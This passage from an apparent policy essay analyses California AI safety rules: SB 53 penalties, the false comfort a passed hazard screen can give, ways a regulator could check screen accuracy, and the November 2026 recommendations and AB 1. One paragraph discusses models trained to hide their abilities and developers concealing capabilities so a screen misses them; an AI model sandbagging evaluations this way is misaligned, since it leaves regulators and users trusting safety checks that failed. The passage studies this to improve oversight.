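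Penalties that scale with a company's resources would also help deter developers from skipping tests. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, the same as the price of a full test in the example. If a developer expected the state to notice a skipped test half the time, the expected penalty for a single violation would be $500,000, so it would save money by breaking the law. A fine based on a percentage of revenue would deter the established company but barely affect a start-up that lives on investment. Basing the fine on revenue or research spending, whichever is larger, would work better.

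### False comfort from a passed screen

In the worked example, the chance that a model is hazardous is 1 in 40 before the screen. Among models that pass, it falls to about 1 in 350 with the better screen and about 1 in 70 with the weaker one. A pass only makes a hazard less likely, but customers and journalists may well treat it as a certificate of safety. Newsom warned of this false sense of security in 2024.

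A regulator would also find it hard to tell which of the two screens it has. It could give full tests to a random sample of models that passed. Testing ten would cost $10 million and find, on average, 0.03 hazardous models with the better screen and 0.14 with the weaker one, so the regulator would probably find none in either case.

Running the screen on models already known to be hazardous, including some that evaluators have trained to hide their abilities, would cost less. If the screen caught 18 out of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. There may not be 20 suitable models, and a developer may hide an ability in a way the evaluators didn't think of. If that method spread, the catch rate could drop sharply with no visible change in the results.

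The sensible reply to the risk of false comfort is to limit what a pass means. The regulator could report that a model "was not flagged" for the hazards on a particular list, and bar developers from advertising the result as approval. It could screen popular models again when testers find better techniques. Developers would still have to report serious incidents, whatever the screen found. These measures would reduce false comfort without removing it. But users may already assume that somebody has checked a small developer's open model, when today such a model usually gets no outside test.

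### California's November 2026 recommendations

California has proposed extending some safety duties more widely, but so far hasn't tied them to a screen. In September 2026, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to consider changes to the state's AI safety laws. According to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a panel of experts advised on the report, which followed cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and companies.

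The Governor of California released the report on 18 November. It recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Companies would also have to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Both would be major changes from SB 53. In July, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

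It's unclear how literally to take "all AI companies". The recommendations responded to the narrower *Executive Order N-9-26*, in which the Governor of California asked about placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of "all large frontier developers", and about independent checks of the safety documents that frontier AI companies already have to file. A company that only builds a chatbot on somebody else's model falls into neither group. If the baseline standards did apply to such companies, the state would need a simple version for them, which could include a cheap screen.

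The report seems to vary duties by size. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, the auditing nonprofit AVERI agrees that a company that invests heavily in AI research should count as a large frontier developer, regardless of its revenue. This would cover the funded start-up, but research spending is still a fact about the developer. The proposals in the governor's summary don't make the amount of testing depend on the results of an earlier test, so they are not staged in the sense described here.

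The report also explicitly leaves it to the legislature to decide who would choose and pay the independent verifiers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in the same Governor of California collection, finds that encouraging. For small developers, these decisions could matter more than the wording of the standards, since a single full test might cost more than half of what they spent on training.

Verifiers are not yet an official profession. The Governor of California's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verification organisations. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity. If the legislature required independent testing immediately, the few qualified evaluators would probably be busy with the largest companies. This is a practical reason to begin with an automated screen for other developers.

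Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards and independent verification, starting in January. According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 implements the November recommendations, and its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories. To cover models below the bill's compute threshold, such as the university group's, legislators could keep the heavier duties at that threshold and add a screening duty that starts at 10²³ operations.
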